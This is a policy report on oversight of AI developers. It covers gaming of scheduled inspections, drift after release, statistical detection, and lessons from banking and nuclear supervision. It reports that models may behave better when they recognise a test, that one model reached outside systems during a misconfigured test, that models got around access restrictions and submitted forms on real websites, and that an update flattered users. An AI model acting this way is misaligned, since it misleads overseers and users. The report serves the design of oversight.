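Individual factories would have struggled to coordinate this, so Zou looked at local governments. Many issue public warnings on days with bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, but it shows that officials could use a legitimate safety measure to improve a reading.

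The gap was smaller at sites that sampled more often. At those that sampled one day in three, it was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at the ones far from a daily monitor. Daily sampling cost about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day, according to EPA figures from 1993.

Continuous monitoring has a different problem, because someone can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a pollution monitor in Jersey City that had stopped working during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. On days when the city issued a pollution alert, the share of scheduled readings the monitor produced fell 28 percentage points from an average of 88%.

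Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. The rules made such shutdowns easy, since a monitor could typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter without consequences. EPA officials suggested that local agencies might be doing maintenance before the pollution arrived. The researchers doubted this, because the shutdowns made the monitors miss the peaks.

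Officials can also game continuous monitoring. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that when China automated its air monitoring, local governments concentrated on the areas near the monitors, with a relative fall of 3.2% in pollution there. An AI developer could similarly improve the systems an automated feed covers and neglect the rest.

### Banks at the end of the quarter

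Banks provide a direct comparison between reporting a snapshot and reporting an average. They borrow large sums through repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short-term loans secured by assets such as government bonds. A bank with fewer repos looks less indebted. Many repos last only one night, so a bank can cut them quickly and resume them a few days later.

*Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) uses confidential daily data on a large part of the US repo market. Non-US banks reported only their quarter-end positions, while US banks also reported their quarterly averages. The non-US banks removed about $170 billion from the market before a typical quarter-end, roughly 10% of the total, and brought it back afterward. US banks showed no comparable dip in this market.

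This wasn't an experiment, and Munyan accepts that other differences between the two groups of banks may have contributed. US banks also show a quarter-end pattern in another repo market, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog.

European data make an innocent explanation less likely. *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, by Bassi, Behn and colleagues, studied 36 large euro-area banks from 2016 to 2021. The banks cut the repos on their balance sheets by about 12.5% before the end of a quarter and by up to 25% before the end of a year. They began to cut two-week loans ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week loans five or six days before, and overnight loans only in the last two days, which is when loans of each length would still have been on the books on the reporting date. Banks with weaker leverage ratios, which compare a bank's own capital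 with its total exposure, cut more.

Averages make this much more expensive. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of repos for the first 85 days of a 90-day quarter and cuts them to $80 billion for the last five. A quarter-end snapshot shows $80 billion, but the average is $98.9 billion. To report an average of $80 billion, the bank would have to borrow less throughout the quarter, which is what the regulator wanted. Bassi and colleagues recommend averages for this reason.

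However, a regulator has to fix every measure that affects the bank. *Persistency of window dressing practices in the U.S. repo markets* (2022) found that strict application of newer banking rules removed the incentive to improve a leverage ratio at quarter-end. But the formula for deposit insurance premiums still gave US banks a reason to do it.

### Who picks the auditor

Frequent inspections are of little use if the inspector has a reason to report good news. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in an experiment in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

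For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers changed the audits in four ways. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, so an auditor who made up a reading risked being caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers hadn't made audits more frequent, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and the repeat measurements. The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together.

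The plan for AI audits is uncomfortably similar to the old Gujarat system. Illinois bars fees that depend on the result, but the developer will still choose and pay its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can audit a frontier developer, though repeating measurements would be easier because a second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests.

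### What an AI developer could time

Evidence from air pollution and banking suggests that gaming is most likely when a measure is easy to change and change back, and matters on a known date. Some facts about an AI developer fit that description much better than others.

| What the overseer wants to know | What a developer could do around a known date |
|---|---|
| Are the safeguards on? | Use stricter settings for a few days |
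| Do staff read the monitors' warnings? | Clear the backlog just before the visit |
| How does the company use its models internally? | Pause the riskiest projects, or start them just after the reporting period ends |
| Did the model pass its tests? | Test it before adding new tools, or submit the best-behaved of several versions |
| What can the most capable model do? | Very little, except keep the model out of sight |
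| How much computing has the company used? | Nothing, unless it falsifies the records |
| Is the security system well designed? | Very little, because a redesign takes months |

These are inferences from other industries, not documented cases. None of the investigations at Anthropic or OpenAI described earlier found that the company had changed its behaviour to suit a reporting date. Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon filters looks like an unnoticed mistake rather than an attempt to pass an inspection.

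A developer would also be more likely to adjust its settings than to stop its research, unless the research itself was what it wanted to hide. Stricter filters for a week might annoy some customers, but the developer could easily reverse them. Pausing internal agents would be far more disruptive for a company whose agents write much of its code.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of passing a noisy safety test. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the best result, its chance of reporting a pass rises to 78%. An overseer can prevent this by requiring the developer to report every run and to identify the exact version it tested.

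Air pollution researchers had a satellite that took readings every day, regardless of the official schedule. Outsiders can similarly test a public AI model whenever they like, but they have no equivalent for internal systems. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, even if its developer hasn't arranged for it to do so.

### Omissions on any schedule

Reporting monthly instead of yearly doesn't make it harder for a developer to hide a fact that it leaves out of every report. Monthly editions with the same wording wouldn't have corrected the understatement in Anthropic's August report.

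More frequent reports can give a company more chances to choose which results to show. If it tracks 20 measures and may highlight any five, it can pick whichever five improved that month. A fixed list of measures, agreed in advance, prevents this. The company can still add explanations, but it can't quietly drop a figure that has got worse.

Redaction is harder to deal with because some of it is justified, such as hiding an unrepaired gap in monitoring from attackers. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators keep editorial control of their reports and state whether any redactions are material to the conclusions. Readers would then at least know when they were missing something important. Letting a regulator read the full text is a stronger protection, because the regulator doesn't have to rely on the evaluator's judgement of what matters.

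### Checks that are harder to prepare for

Unannounced checks are the most direct remedy for a predictable schedule. Varas and colleagues cite a study of random workplace safety inspections in the US. It found that injury rates fell 9.4% at inspected companies compared with uninspected ones. This result shows that random inspections can work, but not that they work better than scheduled ones.

Surprise inspections are difficult at an AI company because staff can change a setting while the inspector passes through reception and asks for a login. Permanent access makes surprise checks much more practical, since an evaluator who already has a desk and an account can look without warning. The evaluator should be able to read the settings without first asking the team responsible for them.

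If a developer keeps good records, an auditor could pick days at random at the end of a quarter and examine the logs from those days. Suppose the developer had switched off a safeguard on nine of the 90 days. Checking five days would give the auditor a 42% chance of finding at least one of the nine, and checking 20 would give a 91% chance. The developer couldn't prepare for this, because it wouldn't know which days the auditor would check until they were over.

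This depends on the developer keeping complete logs and not altering them. California's five-year retention rule covers published safety documents, not daily logs. A developer could guard against later changes by sending the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but it also wouldn't show whether the log was complete in the first place.

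Overseers therefore need a rule for gaps in the logs. Mu and colleagues suggest that regulators fill in missing pollution readings with estimates from nearby monitors or satellites instead of ignoring them. AI logs rarely have a comparable source for such estimates, so an overseer could count unexplained gaps as unmonitored time. Some gaps will be accidental, as many in the Hugging Face transcripts were, but this rule would still give the developer a reason to prevent them.

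Averages work well for steady quantities, such as the share of agent activity that monitors cover, but they can hide a single day that does great harm. A filter that is off for one day in 90 still has an average coverage of 98.9%, but a user could get help with a biological weapon on that day. For safeguards like this, a developer should report the worst day as well as the average.

Employees can reveal things that none of these checks would find. They are present between inspections, and they know if a manager has asked them to clear a backlog before the auditors arrive. In the inspection game, a whistleblower raises *p* even in weeks when no inspector is due. If 30 people know about a shortcut and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given quarter, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them will report it that quarter.

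The real chance could be much lower, because colleagues often have the same loyalties and the same fear of losing their jobs or company shares. Protection from retaliation and a channel for reporting outside the company therefore matter. Illinois' rule on anonymous concerns guarantees only an internal channel. Whistleblowers can't replace scheduled checks, since they can report only what they notice and some will misunderstand what they see. An overseer can use their reports to decide where to look next.

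### Conversations that move off the record

Staff might avoid talking in front of embedded evaluators, and constant access to their messages could also stop them from writing things down. An engineer might discuss a worrying test result in a corridor instead, so the overseer would have more data but see less evidence of problems. This would also hurt the company, because a warning that nobody writes down is less likely to reach the team that needs it. OpenAI's warning signs in May failed to reach the right people even without this pressure.

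A ban on unofficial channels would only partly help. A company can forbid staff to use personal messaging apps for work, but it can't stop them from talking in person. It could also route sensitive reviews through its lawyers and claim that the reviews are confidential.

The objection is much stronger for conversations than for machine records. An agent's commands, a filter's settings and a count of unread warnings exist even if nobody wants to discuss them, and engineers need most of these records to do their jobs. An overseer could monitor the records continuously and ask for staff messages only when investigating a particular problem. Investigations would still expose some candid messages, so staff would have some reason to be careful, but they wouldn't have to assume that an overseer would see every conversation.

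## Can regulators detect a change in a system after its release?

A regulator can detect some changes in a system after its release if someone checks often enough and the checks can reveal the problem. But regulators normally know less than developers, and developers themselves have often learned from customers that an update had gone wrong.

### Six sources of drift

Drift sounds like something that happens to a model, but most of its sources leave the model itself alone.

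| What changes | Example | Same model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | OpenAI retrains GPT-4o, and it starts to flatter users | No |
| The instructions | Obsolete instructions reach the chatbot Grok | Yes |
| The safeguards | Anthropic's bioweapon filters don't run on contractors' conversations | Yes |
| The infrastructure | Anthropic's system sends some requests to the wrong servers | Yes |
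| The tools | A developer gives a chatbot a web browser | Yes |
| The uses | People start asking a chatbot for medical advice | Yes |

The weights are the easiest part to check. A developer could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the weights file, and any retraining would change that fingerprint. But this check would miss the other five kinds of change.

A chatbot's instructions can affect its behavior as much as its training can. Developers usually add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

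Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, point out that a system may also perform differently when someone connects it to a new tool or uses it in a new setting. Developers can't test for uses that nobody has thought of. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Flattery that would do little harm in an answer about a spreadsheet can be dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

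### How long recent changes lasted

OpenAI wrote that account after an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

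Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed more abruptly. An update on the night of 7 July 2025 gave it obsolete instructions, and it posted antisemitic comments on X. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure faults in the summer of 2025 that sent requests to the wrong servers, put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and made some models choose words badly. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the model's default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short.

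Drift can also be slow. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to other responses, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs in later training. By the time the company found the cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. This habit was harmless, but a tendency to deceive users might spread in a similar way.

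| Change | Began | Noticed | Fixed | Present on the last day of a quarter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | No |
| Grok follows old instructions | 7 July 2025 | By 8 July | Disabled 8 July | No |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Late August | 4–16 September on Anthropic's own services | No |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | No |
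| Claude chooses words badly | 25–26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4–12 September | No |
| Claude Code thinks less by default | 4 March 2026 | Soon afterwards | 7 April | Yes |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 10 April | Yes |
| Claude Code has to be brief | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | No |
| OpenAI's models mention goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | Partly, in March 2026 | Yes |
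| Anthropic's bioweapon filters are off for contractors | May 2025 | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Yes |

A regulator that tested these systems only on the last day of each quarter would have missed six of the ten changes. Those six had all ended before the quarter did, so a quarterly report could have recorded them but would have come too late to shorten them. We can't use the table to estimate how long changes usually last, because it includes only changes that somebody noticed and a company then explained.

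Developers can catch some changes before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed on deception and asking for permission, as Pearl reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (2026). In early 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to change this after the GPT-4o episode, and the cancellation suggests that it did. But a test before launch can't catch a server fault or an instruction that arrives a month later.

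### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

The best-known early attempt to measure drift from outside is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

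Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. All the numbers in the first test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so neither could reliably distinguish primes from other numbers. In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers had counted those programs as failures.

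A change in a model's behaviour can matter even if its capabilities stay the same. A hospital whose software expects plain code will have a problem if the model starts formatting its code differently, and honesty is also a kind of behaviour. But a regulator cannot conclude from changed behaviour alone that the model's capabilities have changed. If a model starts refusing questions about viruses, its score on a test of dangerous biology will fall, even though it may know as much as before and a jailbreak may bring the answers back.

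### How long detection takes

Suppose someone checks a system every *T* days, and each check has a probability *q* of catching a particular problem, regardless of what earlier checks found. If the problem starts at a random moment, the first check comes *T*/2 days later on average. It takes 1/*q* checks on average to catch the problem, so after the first check there are 1/*q* − 1 more waits of *T* days each. The mean delay is

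*T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2).

A thorough quarterly check that catches the problem half the time (*T* = 90, *q* = 0.5) has a mean delay of 135 days. A crude daily check that catches it only one time in ten has a mean delay of 9.5 days. Even a perfect quarterly check would take 45 days on average, and a daily check would be faster if it caught the problem just 2.3% of the time.

In practice, daily checks are less effective than this because the same test tends to miss the same changes each time. Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of being unable to reveal a given change, and otherwise catches it 10% of the time. Each check then catches 8% of changes on average. If the checks were independent, the chance of missing a change for 90 days would be about 1 in 1,800. The true chance is about 1 in 5, and it would still be about 1 in 5 after ten years of daily checks.

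Several of the cases above involved blind spots like this. OpenAI could have run its launch tests for GPT-4o every hour without finding the problem, because none of them tracked sycophancy. At Anthropic, the setting that turned off the bioweapon filters for contractors also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, according to The Next Web, so nobody could have found the gap by reading those logs more often. In its February risk report, the company hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

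Internal testing of Claude Code was limited in a different way, because many of Anthropic's staff were not using the same build as the public (InfoQ, 2026). The bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

Adding a different kind of test therefore helps more than repeating the first one. If each test has a one-in-five chance of being unable to detect a change, and their blind spots are unrelated, the chance that neither can detect it is 1 in 25. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and enough surrounding code to understand it, and the model found the bug, which the older Opus 4.6 did not.

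### How many trials a check needs

A regulator also needs enough trials to tell a real change from chance. Suppose a system gives a harmful answer to 1% of test prompts, and an update raises this to 2%. A regulator that tried 100 prompts before the update and 100 after would expect one harmful answer and then two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Statisticians usually design such a comparison so that it raises a false alarm only 5% of the time and catches a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. If the failure rate goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of trials needed for each version is about

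7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Trials for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | About 235,000 |

If the failures are ten times rarer, the regulator needs about ten times as many trials. That may be practical for short questions that software can mark, but it's much less practical for tasks that take an agent hours or answers that a biology expert has to read.

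Small changes in quality are hard to detect too. The instruction that made Claude Code briefer caused a 3% drop on one of Anthropic's broader coding tests, but the tests run before release showed no drop. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, the company would need about 2,900 tasks for each version to detect the change reliably. With 300 tasks for each version, it would detect the change only about 14% of the time. Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the number needed, because neither version can get harder tasks by chance.

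### Adding up small signs

A regulator that tests a system every day can combine the results. A cumulative-sum chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, keeps a running total of how far each day's result exceeds the normal level. If *x* is today's number of failures, the chart updates its total *S* by the rule

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − *k*),

where *k* is slightly more than the normal number of failures. On ordinary days the total stays near zero. The alarm goes off when it passes a threshold *h*.

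Suppose a regulator sends 1,600 prompts a day to a system with a 1% failure rate, so it normally sees about 16 failures a day. It sets *k* at 18 and *h* at 16. An update then raises the failure rate to 1.25%, or about 20 failures a day. Over the next week the regulator counts 19, 22, 17, 24, 21, 20 and 23 failures. The running total is 1, 5, 4, 10, 13, 15 and then 20, so it passes *h* and sets off the alarm on the seventh day. No single day would have stood out, since even without the update a count of 24 or more turns up by chance about once a month.

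A lower threshold catches the change sooner but causes more false alarms.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice the rise to 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 118 days | 6.4 days |
| 16 | 335 days | 8.4 days |
| 20 | 931 days | 10.4 days |

These figures assume that daily results follow a bell curve. Failure counts are slightly skewed, so false alarms would be somewhat more frequent in practice.

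Raising the threshold from 16 to 20 delays detection by two days and nearly triples the time between false alarms. This matters a lot to a regulator that tracks many behaviours at once. With 100 charts and a threshold of 16, it would get a false alarm every three or four days, and its staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. With a threshold of 32, it would get a false alarm about every six months but take about 16 days to notice a real change, which is still far quicker than a quarterly test.

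The chart's normal level should come from the last full assessment. Otherwise, slow drift, like the spread of the goblins, could shift that level before the chart raised an alarm.

Recent models can often recognise that they are being tested, which makes scheduled tests weaker evidence about ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. One limitation Anthropic listed for the analysis in its August risk report was that models might be aware of tests more often than it believed. Neither charts nor more frequent tests help if a model behaves well in every test, so overseers also need evidence from real use.

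### Testing through the public interface

A regulator can buy an account and send a chatbot the same prompts every day without anyone's permission. This costs little, and the developer can't choose which results the regulator sees. But the system the regulator tests may differ from the one people use.

The three changes to Claude Code didn't affect the API, the interface through which programmers use the model directly. Customers complained for weeks, but the automated API monitoring that Brundage and colleagues recommend would not have detected the changes. A regulator would therefore need to test the finished products as well.

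Some faults affect only a few users. The routing fault in August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A regulator sending 100 requests a day would have had a 55% chance of encountering it on a given day. Even then, the answer might have looked normal, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. By the worst hour on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first, so the regulator would have needed to start many separate conversations to get a fair sample.

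A developer can also limit what a public model does without telling the user. In June 2026, Anthropic changed a policy under which Claude Fable 5 detected requests about developing frontier language models and covertly gave less effective help. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. The company had described the policy in its system card, but someone who relied on test results alone couldn't have told whether the model was unable to do the work or the policy was limiting its help.

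### Complaints from users

Users provided the first clues in most of these cases. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the Claude Code faults because people had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in that analysis, but that the symptoms match closely.

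Complaints are hard to interpret while a problem is still going on. Anthropic said that in both August 2025 and March 2026, it struggled to distinguish early reports from normal variation in feedback. On 29 August 2025, complaints jumped after a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers, and its engineers didn't immediately connect the two. A regulator could ask developers for both daily complaint counts and a dated list of every change to instructions, safeguards and servers, because each record is much more useful alongside the other.

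Users also rarely complain about changes they like. They will report a coding assistant that forgets what it was doing, but someone who wants help with a weapon won't report that the filter has stopped working. In the trial of the GPT-4o update, users liked the version that turned out to be sycophantic. Commercial pressure is therefore a good reason for regulators to leave ordinary quality problems to developers, but it gives much less protection against misuse or against harm to people who aren't customers.

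### What the developer's logs contain

The developer has the best evidence about rare failures because it can search millions of real conversations, but it may search them late. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems during a test in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured. The evidence had been in the company's records for about seven months.

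Such searches no longer need many human readers. After discovering the gap in its bioweapon filters, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though The Next Web reports that a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. The result depends on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 missed, which staff could estimate by adding known examples to the search.

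Privacy limits what a regulator should see. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations, which it says made the 2025 faults harder to investigate. A government with unrestricted access to citizens' chats would be much worse than a slow investigation. Stein and Dunlop suggest a less intrusive model. Credit card companies already send Britain's national statistics office a steady flow of anonymised payment records, and regulators could similarly receive totals showing which industries use a model, how often its safeguards block a request, and how often users report a serious failure.

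Developers sometimes tell governments about problems between scheduled reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that got around access restrictions, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved American government websites, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It plans more such reports besides its system cards and risk reports, but it chooses when to publish them and what to include.

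A regulator's most useful request may therefore be modest: the dated list of changes, the results of a fixed set of daily tests on the live products, and monthly totals from the logs. It could then order a larger test when a chart triggered an alarm or the developer made an important change, and ask any embedded evaluators at the company to investigate anything it couldn't explain from the data.

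### What the EU requires after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. A provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because it is very capable.

These duties don't apply in practice yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

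The rules for general-purpose models started applying earlier, on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Code of Practice also requires monitoring after release, and suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

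Both Article 72 and the Code leave routine monitoring to the company, and neither gives the regulator live access to the results. The AI Office can demand information or test a model itself, but it needs a reason to start looking. Between reports, users, journalists or independent researchers will often have to provide that reason.

### Models that anyone can copy

Post-release monitoring mostly assumes that a developer runs its own model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run a copy on their own computers. The developer doesn't receive logs from those copies and can't patch them or switch them off.

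Changes to the model itself are easier to rule out when its weights are open. A downloaded file doesn't change unless somebody changes it, so a hospital can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that it is running the version that researchers tested. It can also keep that version for years, whereas a company that sells access to its own model may replace it at any time. However, the hospital has to do its own monitoring, because nobody else can see its copy.

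The danger comes from people who modify a model after its release. They can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, remove the filters around it or connect it to new tools, and the original developer may never find out. The developer's safety report does not cover these modified versions, no matter how many people publish them.

A regulator can still monitor some of this activity. It can test the most popular modified versions on public sharing sites and ask cloud companies which open models their customers run. Stein and Dunlop note that companies that host models or build applications on them have information about how people use the models. None of these sources covers a copy on a private computer, and a regulator may learn of that copy only after it has caused harm.

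Tests before release therefore matter more for open-weight models. The developer should test how dangerous the model becomes after someone removes its safeguards and retrains it. If the developer discovers a danger after release, it can publish a safer version, but the people who most want the dangerous one can keep their copies.

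## What has continuous oversight achieved in banking, nuclear power and cloud security?

Continuous oversight has given bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors a lot of information about the firms they watch. But at Silicon Valley Bank and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, they had evidence of serious problems and did not act in time. The US government is now trying a more automated version for cloud computing, but it is too new to judge.

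| | Large US banks | US nuclear plants | Cloud services sold to US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What flows continuously | Daily to quarterly data, internal risk reports, regular meetings | What inspectors see and hear on site | Automated security checks every few days |
| What stays periodic | In-depth examinations, yearly ratings | Specialist inspections, some possible only during refuelling | A yearly independent assessment |
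| Government staff per firm | 15 to 20 at the very largest | At least two per plant | No dedicated team |

### Banks: a team for each large firm

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a dedicated team to each bank with $100 billion or more in assets. Bennett notes that in 2014 the teams for the eight largest banks had 15 to 20 people each. The team regularly meets the bank's managers and reads its internal risk reports, then uses what it learns to plan deeper examinations. Some examinations cover one bank, while "horizontal" examinations apply the same questions to several. The team also rates the bank every year.

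Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. If enough customers withdrew their money, the bank would have to sell those bonds at a loss. The Federal Reserve's own review of the failure shows that its supervisors knew of problems at the bank before it failed. Many of their concerns were about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who want their money back.

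| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Gave the bank's liquidity the top rating, "strong" |
| November 2021 | Told the bank about six weaknesses in how it managed liquidity |
| May 2022 | Reported serious weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Rated its governance deficient, and planned an enforcement agreement |
| 1 December 2022 | Warned senior Fed officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession, after net client outflows of $49 billion that year |
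| 10 March 2023 | The bank failed, with the agreement still in draft |

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, the oldest from June 2019. The Fed had marked 12 of them for immediate attention. Of the 31, six concerned liquidity, one concerned how the bank modelled interest-rate risk, and about half concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers. The bank could have fixed a dozen of these problems without becoming less likely to fail.

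Supervisors were slow to act partly because they thought they needed more proof. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on firms and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, although no written policy required this. In late 2021 the team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but the team and more senior staff decided they couldn't justify a downgrade only months after the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory. The downgrade came about nine months later.

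Under the Fed's rules, a deficient rating creates a presumption that supervisors will take enforcement action. But several offices had to agree on the text of the action, and they also considered waiting for further examination results. The bank failed 205 days after the downgrade letter.

The Fed was also short of staff. Between 2016 and 2022, its supervision workforce shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. When Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in assets in February 2021, the Fed had to build a new team to supervise it. The San Francisco office asked for a team of 20, but the team still had only 15 people in December 2022. AI laws that apply above a revenue threshold could cause the same problem, because a fast-growing developer may cross the threshold before anyone is ready to supervise it.

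Much of the delay therefore came after supervisors had found the problems, and hourly data from the bank would not have shortened that part. Better analysis might have helped, though. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and that they did too little about the ones they found. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that supervisors of large banks assess relevant financial indicators as well as forward-looking risks.

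We can't judge from one failure how well bank supervision works on average, because the public doesn't notice when a supervisor persuades a bank to fix a problem early.

### Nuclear power: inspectors at every plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear plant, who work there full time, checking the equipment and watching the operators. Visiting specialists periodically inspect the plant in more depth. Inspectors can reach some parts of a reactor only when it shuts down for refuelling.

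At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, metal tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water inside contains boric acid. If a nozzle cracks, water can seep out and evaporate, leaving acid that corrodes the steel. On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles happened to find a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches in the lid. It went through more than six inches of steel to a thin stainless-steel lining, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The lining had been holding back the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do.

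A resident inspector had seen a sign of the problem about two years earlier, when someone showed the inspector a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid during the 2000 refuelling shutdown. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated the case and reproduced the picture in its report.

The rust may have seemed less alarming because the industry had concluded in 1993 that leaking nozzles were unlikely to corrode a lid badly. It expected plants to detect the leaks first, and the NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. An inspector who believed this could easily have treated the rust as a cleaning problem. Having an inspector on site every day doesn't help much if the inspector and the company share a mistaken belief.

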